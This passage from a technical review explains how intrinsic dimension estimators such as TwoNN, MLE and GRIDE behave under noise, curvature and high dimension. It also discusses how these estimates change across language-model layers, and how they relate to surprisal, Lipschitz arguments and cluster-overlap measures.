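Facco and colleagues originally estimated $d$ by fitting a line instead of using the sum. If $F(\mu)$ is the share of ratios up to $\mu$, plotting $-\log(1-F(\mu))$ against $\log \mu$ should give a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. In tests with 2,500 points, they obtained 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces were joined to remove its edges, and 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions. They obtained only 6.05 for a 20-dimensional cloud with extreme outliers, because a few very large ratios dominated the fit. Dropping the largest 10% of the ratios changed that estimate to 22.16 and left the other two almost unchanged, so they made this step standard.

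### Wider neighbourhoods

Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), which dates from 2004, applies the same reasoning to the $k$ nearest neighbours of a point. Let $T_j$ be the distance from the point to its $j$-th neighbour, and let $s_j = T_k/T_j$ be how many times farther away the $k$-th neighbour is. The inverse of the estimate is the mean logarithm of these ratios:

$$\frac{1}{\hat{d}} = \frac{\log s_1 + \log s_2 + \dots + \log s_{k-1}}{k-1}$$

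If the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the three logarithms are 0.262, 0.167 and 0.080. Their mean is 0.170, so the estimate is about 5.9. Researchers usually combine estimates from many points by averaging the inverses and inverting the result. Estimates of 5 and 20 thus give 8, whereas a simple average would give 12.5. With $k = 2$ and this averaging method, the MLE becomes TwoNN.

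GRIDE, short for generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, also looks beyond the second neighbour but uses only two distances per point. Denti and colleagues designed it to reduce the overlap between the neighbourhoods of different points, since overlapping neighbourhoods produce ratios that are not independent. The ratio $\mu$ compares the distance to the $n_2$-th neighbour with the distance to the $n_1$-th. The ball that reaches the nearer neighbour takes up a share $v = \mu^{-d}$ of the volume of the ball that reaches the farther one. At constant density, this share has the probability density

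$$g(v) = \frac{v^{\,n_1-1}\,(1-v)^{\,n_2-n_1-1}}{B(n_1,\,n_2-n_1)}, \qquad 0 < v < 1$$

where $B$ is the beta function, which makes the total probability equal one. No simple formula gives the best $d$, so a computer searches for the value that maximises the likelihood of all the observed ratios.

The usual choice is $n_2 = 2n_1$. The neighbourhood scale $k$ is then $n_2$, the rank of the farther neighbour, and $k = 2$ gives TwoNN again. For large $k$, the larger ball holds twice as many points as the smaller one, so its volume is about twice as large. Then $\mu^d \approx 2$, which gives $d \approx \log 2 / \log \mu$. For example, if the 64th neighbour is typically 7.2% farther away than the 32nd, the dimension is about 10.

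Researchers choose very different scales. Viswanathan and colleagues used $k = 4$ for the 1,024 tokens of a single prompt, after comparing scales from 2 to 256 on one prompt. They found that the density stayed roughly constant out to about 20 neighbours. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) used six scales from 16 to 512 on last-token clouds of 10,000 points. They found that repeated final words affect the estimate differently at different scales. Schulte and Rügamer averaged over six scales from 2 to 64. An ID estimate is therefore incomplete without its scale, and two estimates are comparable only if their scales and sample sizes match. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026) offer a method for choosing the neighbourhood in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood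 identification*.

A single estimate for the whole cloud also hides differences between regions. *Less is More* (2025) sampled 60,000 token vectors from RoBERTa, a small language model, and applied TwoNN separately to the 128 nearest neighbours of each. The estimates varied widely across tokens, which is consistent with a cloud made of pieces with different dimensions. Some of that variation is random error, because with 128 ratios the formula for the standard deviation gives about 9% of the true dimension even if every region has the same dimension.

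### Noise and scale

Noise, meaning small variation in directions that don't matter for the question at hand, raises estimates when the distances to the neighbours are about as small as the noise. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a spiral in three dimensions, where a single number determines all three coordinates, and added random noise to each coordinate. The true ID is 1, but TwoNN returned 2.99 because, at small scales, the noise spreads the points in all three dimensions.

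In another test, they scattered 50,000 points over a flat surface and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in one extra direction. When the average neighbour distance was about 0.01, the estimate was 2.85. By a distance of 0.08, GRIDE with $n_2 = 2n_1$ had settled at about 2.1. Larger values of $n_2/n_1$ needed distances of 0.14 to 0.18 to reach the same estimate, so they recommend a ratio of 2. With noise in 20 extra directions, the estimate did not fall to about 2.2 until the distance reached 0.2, twenty times the standard deviation of the noise.

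Adding data can therefore make an estimate worse, because the neighbours are closer and reveal more of the noise. To address this, Facco and colleagues thinned out the data and looked for a plateau, a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant. For a noisy flat sheet, they found a plateau at an estimate of 2, with about 1,000 points. But thinning leaves few points for the largest distances, and Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) point out in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* that this causes substantial statistical errors. GRIDE can reach the same distances by raising $k$ and keeping all the points.

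What counts as noise depends on the question. Incidental wording might be noise in a study of instructions, but it would be the subject of a study of style. A plateau in the estimated dimension shows only that the estimate is stable over a range of distances, not that it counts the directions the researcher cares about.

### Curvature and uneven density

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) explain in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* that many estimators treat the neighbourhood of a point as flat, an approximation that gets worse farther from the point.

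The circle shows what happens when the neighbourhood is too large. If 1,000 points are evenly spaced around a circle and $k = 16$, the neighbours of a point lie on a short, nearly straight arc. The 16th neighbour is about twice as far away as the 8th, so the ratio $\mu$ is about 2 and the approximation $\log 2/\log \mu$ gives about 1. With $k = 500$, the neighbourhood covers half the circle. Straight-line distances cut across the bend, so the 500th neighbour is only 1.85 times as far away as the 250th, and the estimate rises to 1.13. With $k$ close to 1,000, the $k$th neighbour is almost on the opposite side of the circle and the $(k/2)$th is about a quarter of the way round. The ratio is then about $\sqrt{2}$ and the estimate is about 2, the dimension of the plane in which the circle lies.

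Raising $k$ to reduce the effect of noise therefore increases the risk of error from curvature. It also requires the density to be constant over a larger region. Uneven density can bias an estimate in either direction, depending on whether density rises or falls with distance from the point. TwoNN is the least exposed to uneven density because it uses the smallest neighbourhood.

The assumption that the points are independent draws can also fail. It is reasonable for last-token clouds if the researcher samples the prompts at random, but harder to defend for the tokens of a single prompt, because attention makes each hidden state depend on earlier ones. Viswanathan and colleagues reported that the ratios in their data followed the predicted distribution, and that two estimators of other types gave qualitatively similar results. Those checks support the comparison between prompts more than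 the absolute dimension estimates.

### Why high dimensions look lower

The number of points needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimension. If 5,000 points are spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1, we expect one of them to lie within $5{,}000^{-1/d}$ of the centre. That distance is 0.014 in two dimensions and 0.84 in 50 dimensions, most of the way to the edge. Reducing it to 0.1 in 50 dimensions would take $10^{50}$ points.

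The nearest neighbours in such a cloud are therefore not local. A typical point lies near the edge, so part of any ball around it that is large enough to hold a neighbour falls outside the cloud. As the radius $r$ grows, more of the ball falls outside, and the number of neighbours rises more slowly than $r^d$. The estimator therefore gives a dimension lower than $d$.

Schulte and Rügamer measured this bias by spreading 5,000 points evenly through balls of known dimension, with 20 random datasets for each. Both TwoNN and the MLE with $k = 20$ gave estimates far below the true dimension, and the gap widened as the dimension rose. Other values of $k$ did not remove the bias. When Schulte and Rügamer held the true ID at 50 and raised the ambient dimension, the estimates remained too low by about the same amount.

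Facco and colleagues report the opposite error, an overestimate, for ordinary cubes and Gaussian clouds, and they attribute it to sharp boundaries. Their tests went only up to 20 dimensions. The 2026 simulations used balls, which also have sharp boundaries, but produced underestimates, so sharp boundaries do not always lead to overestimates. The newer simulations are the better guide for high dimensions because they cover that range.

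Many studies respond to the bias by calling their estimates lower bounds, which is correct only if high dimension is the only source of error. Noise and curvature can push an estimate above the true value, so an estimate of 50 for real hidden states is neither a lower nor an upper bound unless a researcher can rule them out. Comparing two estimates does not always cancel the bias, because the bias depends on the dimension and shape of the point cloud. Schulte and Rügamer argue that estimates across a model's layers cannot show the true dimension, even in relative terms.

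Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux cite a proof that, for well-behaved manifolds with bounded curvature, the best possible estimator's worst-case probability of error falls exponentially as the sample grows. But the proof does not specify the constants, so researchers cannot use it to calculate how many prompts they need. Benchmarks are also of limited help, because the test manifolds in Binnie and colleagues' survey have at most 96 coordinates, compared with 4,096 in many language models. Binnie and colleagues also found that settings tuned to one benchmark dataset often suit only that dataset.

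### Linear measures of dimension

Other measures ignore neighbours and ask how a cloud's variance is divided among its principal components. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances along these components, and let $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ be each one's share of the total. Three common summaries are

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad m_{90} = \min\Big\{m : \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \ge 0.9\Big\}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

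The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix. The participation ratio, PR, equals $m$ if $m$ components share the variance equally and is close to 1 if one component holds nearly all of it. $m_{90}$ is the number of components needed to account for 90% of the variance. $H$ is the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is largest when the variance is spread evenly, and $e^H$ converts it into an equivalent number of equally important components. The effective rank applies the same formula to the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the $\lambda_i$.

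Points spread evenly around a circle have the same variance in both directions of its plane, so $p_1 = p_2 = 1/2$. The participation ratio is $1/(1/4 + 1/4) = 2$, $m_{90}$ is 2, and $H$ is $\log 2$, so $e^H$ is 2. All three measures equal 2, although the circle has an ID of 1.

| Cloud | True ID | PR | $m_{90}$ | $e^H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
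| Ellipse with 80% of the variance along one axis | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Solid cloud with 92% of the variance in one direction and 0.1% in each of 80 others | 81 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.9 |

The last row shows that linear measures can also fall far below the ID. Eighty directions with little variance still count as independent directions of movement, but they barely affect the shares. The three summaries also disagree, because the participation ratio gives most weight to the largest components while the entropy gives more weight to the small ones. Any cut-off such as 90% is arbitrary, and Binnie and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind can be very sensitive to the choice.

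Representations in language models bend often enough for the difference to matter. Gurnee and colleagues' character-count curve has an ID of 1 but extends over six components. Local principal component analysis can recover the lower number by analysing a small neighbourhood instead of the whole cloud. On an arc covering a sixteenth of a circle, for instance, a single component holds about 99.7% of the variance. Like other ID estimators, this method has problems with scale and noise.

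Linear measures of a whole cloud are easy to interpret because they describe how evenly the variance is spread over perpendicular directions, whether or not the points lie on a manifold. The sample size limits their values, since $N$ points can vary in at most $N-1$ directions. The 240 sad stories in Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte's data cannot have a participation ratio above 239, even in a model with thousands of coordinates. A high ID estimate and a low participation ratio for the same cloud do not contradict each other, because they measure different properties.

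### The other "intrinsic dimension"

In research on fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model for a particular task, the same term refers to the model's weights. It is the smallest number of adjustable parameters with which training can reach a chosen level of performance. If $\theta_0$ holds the model's $D$ original parameters, training is restricted to

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \Pi(\theta_d), \qquad d_{\text{int}} = \min\{d : A(d) \ge \tau\}$$

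Here $\theta_d$ is a list of $d$ adjustable numbers, $\Pi$ expands them into a change to all $D$ parameters, $A(d)$ is the accuracy after training, and $\tau$ is the required accuracy. This definition does not involve a cloud of hidden states.

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* to study chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They trained Gemma-3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on the same school mathematics problems with solutions in 14 styles. To limit the number of adjustable parameters, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two narrow matrices. For each style, they tried 30 sizes of correction and recorded the smallest that reached the same threshold accuracy on the training problems.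 The threshold was 90% of the best training accuracy any style achieved after one pass through the data.

Solutions written as programs and then executed needed 1.49 million parameters, and short written explanations needed 3.92 million. Adding four irrelevant steps to the short explanations raised the number to 2,730 million. Answers without any reasoning needed 5,246 million. This is more than the model itself contains, because a full-size LoRA correction stores two matrices for each one it changes. Styles that needed fewer parameters generally led to higher accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The length of the reasoning was a much weaker predictor, at 0.31.

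These numbers depend on the accuracy threshold and the type of correction, so Prasad and colleagues rely on the order of the styles rather than the absolute values. A style that needs few trainable parameters does not necessarily produce a cloud of hidden states with a low ID, because the parameter count describes how much a model's weights must change to learn a task, while the ID of the cloud describes how hidden states vary between inputs when the weights are fixed.

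## How intrinsic dimension changes across layers

Every layer of a transformer produces hidden states with the same number of coordinates, but the point clouds these states form can have very different intrinsic dimensions (IDs). Plotting the ID estimate for each layer in order gives a layer profile. In many models, the estimate rises in the early or middle layers, peaks and later falls. Researchers agree on this pattern far more than on how to interpret it.

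### Proteins and images

Valeriani and colleagues first reported this profile in transformers, though their main experiments did not involve language. (Ansuini and colleagues had reported a similar hump in 2019 for convolutional networks, an older type of image model.) Valeriani's team ran 25,299 proteins through ESM-2, a family of models that fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and 90,000 photographs through Image GPT, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. They averaged the hidden states of each protein or photograph over all positions to get one point, then estimated the ID of these points with TwoNN.

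In the protein models, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaked within the first third of the layers, at about 20, 25 and 32 for models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the network, before rising towards its input value in the last layers. In the image models, the estimate peaked at about 25, 28 and 32, from the smallest model to the largest. It fell to around 22 about 40% of the way through the network, then rose to a second, lower peak in the two larger models.

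Valeriani and colleagues also measured how often a point's nearest neighbours shared its label. For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group with a common ancestor, and close relatives were excluded. The share of matching neighbours grew during the peak, reached about 0.8 on the low plateau and dropped to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For photographs, the share was highest near the dip after the first peak, at 0.35 in the largest model. For both proteins and photographs, proximity reflects meaning best after the peak. Valeriani and colleagues compare the process to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, but with an expansion before the compression.

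Training produces this shape. Image GPT's profile was flat before training, and in both model families the early peak appeared before the compression. The evidence for text was only preliminary. Llama-2-70B's profile had three peaks and two dips, and sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first dip.

### The abstraction phase in language models

Emily Cheng and colleagues applied the method to clouds of last-token representations and found a peak in intrinsic dimension in the intermediate layers of several language models. The peak occurred at the layers where the models could first perform complex linguistic tasks. They called this stage an abstraction phase, in which a model moves from the surface form of the words to grammar and meaning.

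This may be compatible with the protein and image results, even though the labels there were clearest after the peak, because the two studies measured different things. A probe can find a label along a direction that holds little of the variance, whereas nearest neighbours share a label only if it strongly affects distances. A property could therefore become readable by a probe at the peak and dominate the distances later, once other differences have shrunk.

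In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on six base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They split 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each into five sets of 10,000 and applied TwoNN to the last-token representations. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models, and three had another peak near the end. Probes for swapped words, reversed clauses or a word that did not fit tended to do best in the layers of the main peak, although the results were noisy.

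To investigate which kind of processing causes the peak on ordinary text, Baroni and colleagues also compared sentences that differ in one respect. One pair of datasets contrasts sentences like "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" with sentences like "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting", but with four clauses instead of two. The words are otherwise the same and in the same order, but "that" nests each clause inside the one before. In the early layers, the two kinds of sentence had similar intrinsic dimension estimates. In five models, the nested sentences began to have higher estimates at or just before the layers where ordinary text peaked, and in Qwen this happened much earlier. The gap was smaller with three clauses and slight or absent with two.

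Two other contrasts did not line up with the peak in this way. In the first, "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The harder sentence had the higher ID, but mostly before the peak. After the peak the gap closed, and it reversed in four of the six models. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this happens because the estimate comes from the last token, and only the easier sentence ends inside a nested clause. In the second contrast, sentences with an ambiguous structure had slightly higher IDs than unambiguous ones at most layers.

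They also removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. For the nested and unnested sentences, four of the six models did so clearly less often when the missing layer was within the peak. The other contrasts showed no such drop. So the layers at the peak seem to matter for nested structure in particular. Removing a layer removes everything it does, however, so the experiment does not show that the high dimension itself matters.

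The peak was highest for the 100-word passages, lower for the 18-word nested sentences, and lower still for sentences of 8 to 13 words. Comparing peak heights between a long system prompt and a one-line request would therefore mix the effect of length with any effect of the instruction.

### Choosing an answer

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, linked the profile to the moment when a model settles on an answer. They gave 28 open-weight models multiple-choice questions, answered by letter, on subjects such as grammar, news topics, film reviews, science and causal reasoning. They estimated the ID with TwoNN, the MLE and GRIDE.

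At the last token, the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the feed-forward updates showed a clear hump across layers, while the ID of the hidden states after each update was added changed more gradually. Most estimates lay between 5 and 37, against ambient dimensions of 768 to 4,096. The hump does not directly replicate the peak in other studies, because those studies measured the accumulated hidden state, whereas the ID of an update measures how varied a single layer's contribution is across prompts.

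To see at which layer a model reaches its answer, Joshi and colleagues applied the final readout to the hidden state after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. On science questions, the sharpest rise in accuracy followed the ID peak. On questions about cause and effect, accuracy rose as the ID fell. They report a correlation and do not claim that compression causes the decision.

With arithmetic prompts, by contrast, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise just after the ID of the hidden states reached a low point, so a peak in ID is not a general sign of a decision. The ID in the last layer was also a poor guide to performance. It had a weak negative correlation with accuracy among Llama models, which disappeared among models that beat the baseline.

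| Study | Models | What one point represents | Estimator | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2, 35 million to 3 billion parameters | A protein, averaged over positions | TwoNN | Peak of 20 to 32, plateau of 5 to 7, final rise |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Image GPT, 76 million to 1.4 billion parameters | An image, averaged over positions | TwoNN | Peak of 25 to 32, then a fall; second peak in the larger two |
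| Baroni and colleagues | Six language models, 7 to 14 billion parameters | The last token of a text | TwoNN | Peak in the middle layers, second late peak in three models |
| Joshi and colleagues | 28 language models | The last token of a question | MLE, TwoNN, GRIDE | Hump in feed-forward updates, smoother hidden states |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Four language models, about 7 to 8 billion parameters | One token within a text | GRIDE | Peak in the early to middle layers |

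### Why shuffling has opposite effects

Shuffling the words of a text keeps its vocabulary but destroys its grammar and most of its meaning. Emily Cheng and colleagues found that shuffled text has a lower ID than ordinary text in last-token clouds, while Viswanathan and colleagues found that it has a higher ID in prompt-level clouds.

They cut texts of 1,024 tokens into equal blocks and shuffled the blocks, from four blocks of 256 tokens in the mildest version to single tokens in the strongest. In a sample text, the ID peak in Llama-3-8B rose as the shuffling became more thorough. The average over 2,244 texts was also higher after full shuffling. Since each shuffled text contains the same tokens as the original, a change in vocabulary cannot explain the difference.

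The results are compatible because a point has different kinds of neighbours in the two clouds. In a prompt-level cloud, its neighbours are other tokens from the same text. A coherent text stays on related subjects and its tokens draw on overlapping context, so their hidden states can vary together in relatively few directions. Shuffling disrupts these relations. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that representations that share meaning have a lower ID.

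In a last-token cloud, each point comes from a different text and summarises what the model has gathered from it. Coherent texts can differ in subject, grammatical structure and likely continuation. Shuffling removes much of this variation, so the last token has fewer kinds of difference to represent. The contrast between the clouds also appears in the typical estimates, which Viswanathan and colleagues give as about 40 for last-token clouds and about 10 for prompt-level clouds.

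Shuffling supports the abstraction reading for last-token clouds, because a peak that depended only on which words occur should survive it. This support is limited because text like this is rare in training data, and models may process it abnormally. For instructions, an increase in ID could mean that the requests have become more varied if the cloud contains the last tokens of many prompts, or that the tokens have become less related if the cloud contains the tokens of one prompt.

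### Dimension and surprisal

Shuffled text is also harder to predict. Surprisal measures this difficulty as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of $N$ tokens, the average is

$$\text{surprisal} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_i$. A token with a predicted probability of one half contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a hundred contributes 4.6.

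Viswanathan and colleagues found that average surprisal correlated positively with the logarithm of the prompt-level ID across 2,244 texts. The correlation appeared in all four models from the early layers onwards, and with two other estimators in Llama. This is surprising at first, because the model computes its probabilities only after the last layer.

The explanation starts at the last layer. The readout is a linear map that turns hidden states into logits, the raw scores for each vocabulary entry. The logarithms of the ID before and after the readout had a correlation of 0.98. The ID of the logits had a correlation of 0.6 with the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Over a long text, average entropy and average surprisal were nearly equal. Texts with a high ID in the last layer also tended to have a high ID in earlier layers,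 with correlations above 0.6.

A toy case shows why entropy might grow with dimension. Suppose that only $K$ tokens can come next and that every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The possible predictions then form a set of dimension $K-1$, and their expected entropy is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{K} \approx \log K - 0.42$$

for large $K$. With 10 tokens it is 1.93, and with 40 it is 3.28. But in this example each extra dimension brings another possible token, so entropy has to grow. Real logits could vary in many directions while one token always keeps nearly all the probability.

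In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) dispute the link between intrinsic dimension (ID) and prediction loss. They analysed 172,750 texts of at least 150 tokens, mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. Their estimator, persistent homology dimension, measures how the points of a cloud connect at different scales. ID correlated clearly with the model's prediction loss, but only weakly after they divided the loss by text length. Some dependence remained among texts with a very low ID.

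They also show theoretically that entropy can change while intrinsic dimension stays the same. Entropy depends on where the hidden states lie relative to the vocabulary vectors in the readout. If several synonyms lie close to a hidden state, the model may divide its probability among them, which raises the entropy without changing the shape of the cloud of hidden states. The argument does not show that this happens in ordinary text.

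Viswanathan and colleagues cut every text to 1,024 tokens, so length cannot explain the correlation they found. The studies also use different estimators, models and collections of text. A minority of highly repetitive texts, with both low ID and low surprisal, could produce a correlation in one collection that is nearly absent in another. Until someone runs both estimators on the same texts of equal length, a prompt's ID is not a reliable substitute for its surprisal.

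### The argument that dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that layer profiles do not show the true ID at all, even in relative terms. Their argument begins with a property of functions. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if some fixed number $L$ satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

for all points $x$ and $y$. The function may stretch distances, but never by more than a factor of $L$. Linear maps, common activation functions, normalisation steps and additions all have this property, and so does any chain of them. They conclude that almost all neural networks consist of Lipschitz layers.

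A Lipschitz function cannot increase the pointwise dimension, which measures how quickly the probability inside a ball shrinks with its radius. Suppose that $P$ gives the probabilities before the layer and $Q$ those after it. Every point within $r$ of $x$ ends up within $Lr$ of $f(x)$, so

$$Q\big(B(f(x),Lr)\big) \ge P\big(B(x,r)\big)$$

We then take logarithms and divide by $\log(Lr)$, which is negative for small $r$, so the inequality reverses. As $r$ approaches zero, the effect of the constant $L$ vanishes, so the dimension at $f(x)$ is no higher than at $x$. For example, a Lipschitz function can stretch and fold a sheet of paper, but it cannot turn the sheet into a solid block.

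If every layer is such a function, the true dimension can only stay the same or fall. Yet the estimates rise, as Schulte and Rügamer confirmed with 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and in several image networks. They conclude that the estimators do not track even the direction in which the true dimension changes. The argument also applies to a cloud made of several manifolds, because the inequality holds at each point separately. When they estimated the ID of single classes of photographs in a convolutional network, the estimates still rose.

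For language models, they also rely on their proof that a finite vocabulary makes the pointwise dimension zero at every layer. This proof does not need the Lipschitz property. They do not extend the result to images. Digital images are also discrete, but a smooth change from one image to another makes sense, and they regard pixels as an approximation to something continuous.

### Why last-token clouds escape the theorem

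The first argument has a gap when the cloud contains only last tokens. What follows is an inference from the architecture, not a result from Schulte and Rügamer or the other studies above. Their theorem compares a cloud with the result of applying one function to each of its points. But the last token's next hidden state depends on the whole prompt:

$$x_n^{l+1} = g\left(x_1^{l}, x_2^{l}, \dots, x_n^{l}\right)$$

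When two passages both end in "river", their last tokens start with the same embedding, but attention can give them different hidden states after the first layer. A function has only one output for each input, so no function of the last token's state alone, Lipschitz or otherwise, describes this step.

A Lipschitz layer can raise the dimension of the last-token cloud. Suppose each prompt has two tokens, where the first token's state can lie anywhere in a square and the second token's state is always zero. If the layer adds half of the first state to the second, it is Lipschitz as a function of both states together, but the last-token cloud goes from a single point, with dimension zero, to a filled square, with dimension two.

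Experiments often measure a token that has only one or a few possible starting embeddings. In the arithmetic task that Joshi and colleagues used, every prompt has the form "Q:What is 12 plus 7? A:". All prompts end in the same token, so the last-token embeddings start as a single point and must spread out for the model to give different answers. The nested sentences of Baroni and colleagues end in one of 65 verbs, so 10,000 sentences start with at most 65 distinct last-token embeddings. In vision transformers, Schulte and Rügamer measured a special summary token that starts with the same learned vector for every image.

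Schulte and Rügamer state that a hidden state depends on the previous layer's states at all positions up to its own, yet they apply the theorem to last-token clouds. Their appendix discusses attention to address a different problem. Standard attention is Lipschitz only on bounded sets of inputs, so they restrict the theorem to such sets. This restriction controls how much a layer can stretch distances between whole prompts, but it does not make the last token's next state a function of its current state alone.

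The theorem does apply to whole prompts. For prompts of $n$ tokens, all the hidden states at one layer can form a single point with $n$ times as many coordinates. The next layer is a function of that point, and keeping only the last token is a Lipschitz operation too. On bounded inputs this gives

$$\dim(\text{last tokens at layer } l) \le \dim(\text{whole prompts at layer } l) \le \dim(\text{whole prompts at the input})$$

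The last-token cloud can therefore gain dimensions from one layer to the next, as long as it never has more than the whole input had.

Averages over positions have the same problem, because two sequences with equal averages at one layer may have different averages at the next. Prompt-level clouds have it too, because two occurrences of "the" in one text start at the same point and separate as they incorporate different context. But in a convolutional network, the whole representation at one layer determines the whole representation at the next, so the objection still applies.

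Schulte and Rügamer also propose, as a minimum test for future estimators, that estimates should not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. An accurate estimator would fail this test on last-token clouds that start as a single point and then spread, because its estimate has to rise.

The finite-vocabulary argument still holds because it concerns the function from a whole prompt to a hidden state. But an estimate at larger distances can still be meaningful when the strict dimension is zero. For example, the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku are whole numbers, so the average hidden states for each count are separate points, which strictly have dimension zero. At a coarser scale, these points trace a curve that helps explain how the model breaks lines. Estimates are also still biased downward at high dimensions, so the height of a peak remains unreliable.

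The gap in the theorem does not prove that the profiles are accurate. The simplest argument for an abstraction phase is also weaker, since the intrinsic dimension of last-token representations can rise merely because the last token has begun to collect context. The nested sentences are better evidence because both versions contain almost the same words, yet their intrinsic dimensions begin to differ around particular layers.

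### What else could produce the profile

Schulte and Rügamer looked for other causes of the rise in their three language models. The ambient dimension could not be the cause, since it is 4,096 at every layer. The average cosine similarity between prompts was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia, and it changed little across layers. But the distances between neighbours grew steadily. In the early layers, the distances to the nearest and 64th neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratio closer to 1 and raised the estimate. Later, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimate fell.

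The growth in distance closely followed the growth in the length of the hidden states. This suggests that a model adds the specific context of each prompt to its last token, which moves different prompts into different areas of the space.

Growth in length is not enough to explain the rise. If a layer only doubled the length of every hidden state, the ratios would stay the same. A layer must also add something different to each prompt. Suppose that two neighbours of a point lie at distances of 1 and 1.1, and that the layer's updates place all prompts a further distance of 2 apart in new, perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distances become

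$$\sqrt{1^2+2^2} \approx 2.24 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{1.1^2+2^2} \approx 2.28$$

The ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.02. If every point had these ratios, the TwoNN estimate would rise from about 10 to about 49. But many points can be equally far apart only if they spread in many directions. In this example, the cloud gains dimensions through the growing distances, so the two are not competing explanations. Convolutional networks also provide evidence against length as a general cause, because their representations tend to shrink across layers while their ID estimates rise early on.

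The other candidate is the eigenvalue entropy, which measures how evenly a cloud's variance is spread over its principal components. In all three language models, it rose steeply in the early layers and fell later, much like the ID estimate. The two were also similar in vision transformers and convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer therefore propose that the familiar ID profile reflects how the spread of variance over straight directions changes across layers.

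This reading does not require a manifold, and a Lipschitz layer can increase the entropy. For example, a flat cloud of points with variance 99 in one direction and 1 in the other has an entropy of 0.06. Stretching the narrow direction by a factor of ten makes the variances 99 and 100 and raises the entropy to 0.69, while the dimension stays at two. A rise in entropy can therefore mean that a layer has enlarged differences that were already present.

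Two curves that rise and then fall will look alike even if they measure different things, so the similar profiles are only suggestive. The values can also be far apart. For the tokens of single texts, Pedashenko and colleagues found a local ID of about 10 but estimated about 60 linear directions from a comparison with principal components. They take this gap as a sign of strong curvature. Schulte and Rügamer recommend reporting entropy alongside ID. For a set of instructions, the most informative layers would be those where the two profiles differ, because a change in the spread of variance alone would not explain the ID profile there.

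## Clusters, overlap and separability

Unlike intrinsic dimension, overlap depends on how the points are labeled. To find out whether a model represents two kinds of prompt separately, a researcher labels each point, for instance with the emotion of a story or the instruction in a prompt, and checks whether points with different labels occupy the same region. Two groups can overlap almost completely by one measure and not at all by another.

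For example, take two groups of 1,000 points in 101 dimensions. On the first axis, one group centres on −0.5 and the other on 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. On each of the other 100 axes, both groups follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first axis could represent which of two instructions a prompt contains, and the other axes everything else about the prompt.

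### Distances between points

The silhouette score compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group:

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the mean distance from point $i$ to the other points with its label, and $b_i$ is the mean distance to the points of the nearest other group. The average score over all points is close to 1 for compact groups that lie far apart, close to 0 for groups that coincide, and negative if points tend to lie closer to another group than to their own. Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte use this score to check how the same stories group under different questions.

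In the example, two points from the same group are about $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.14$ apart, because each of the 100 shared axes adds 2 to the squared distance on average. Two points from different groups also differ by about 1 on the first axis, which makes the distance about $\sqrt{201} \approx 14.18$. The silhouette is therefore about 0.035/14.18, or 0.0025, so by this measure the groups overlap almost completely. Rescaling every axis to the same variance raises the silhouette only to about 0.01.

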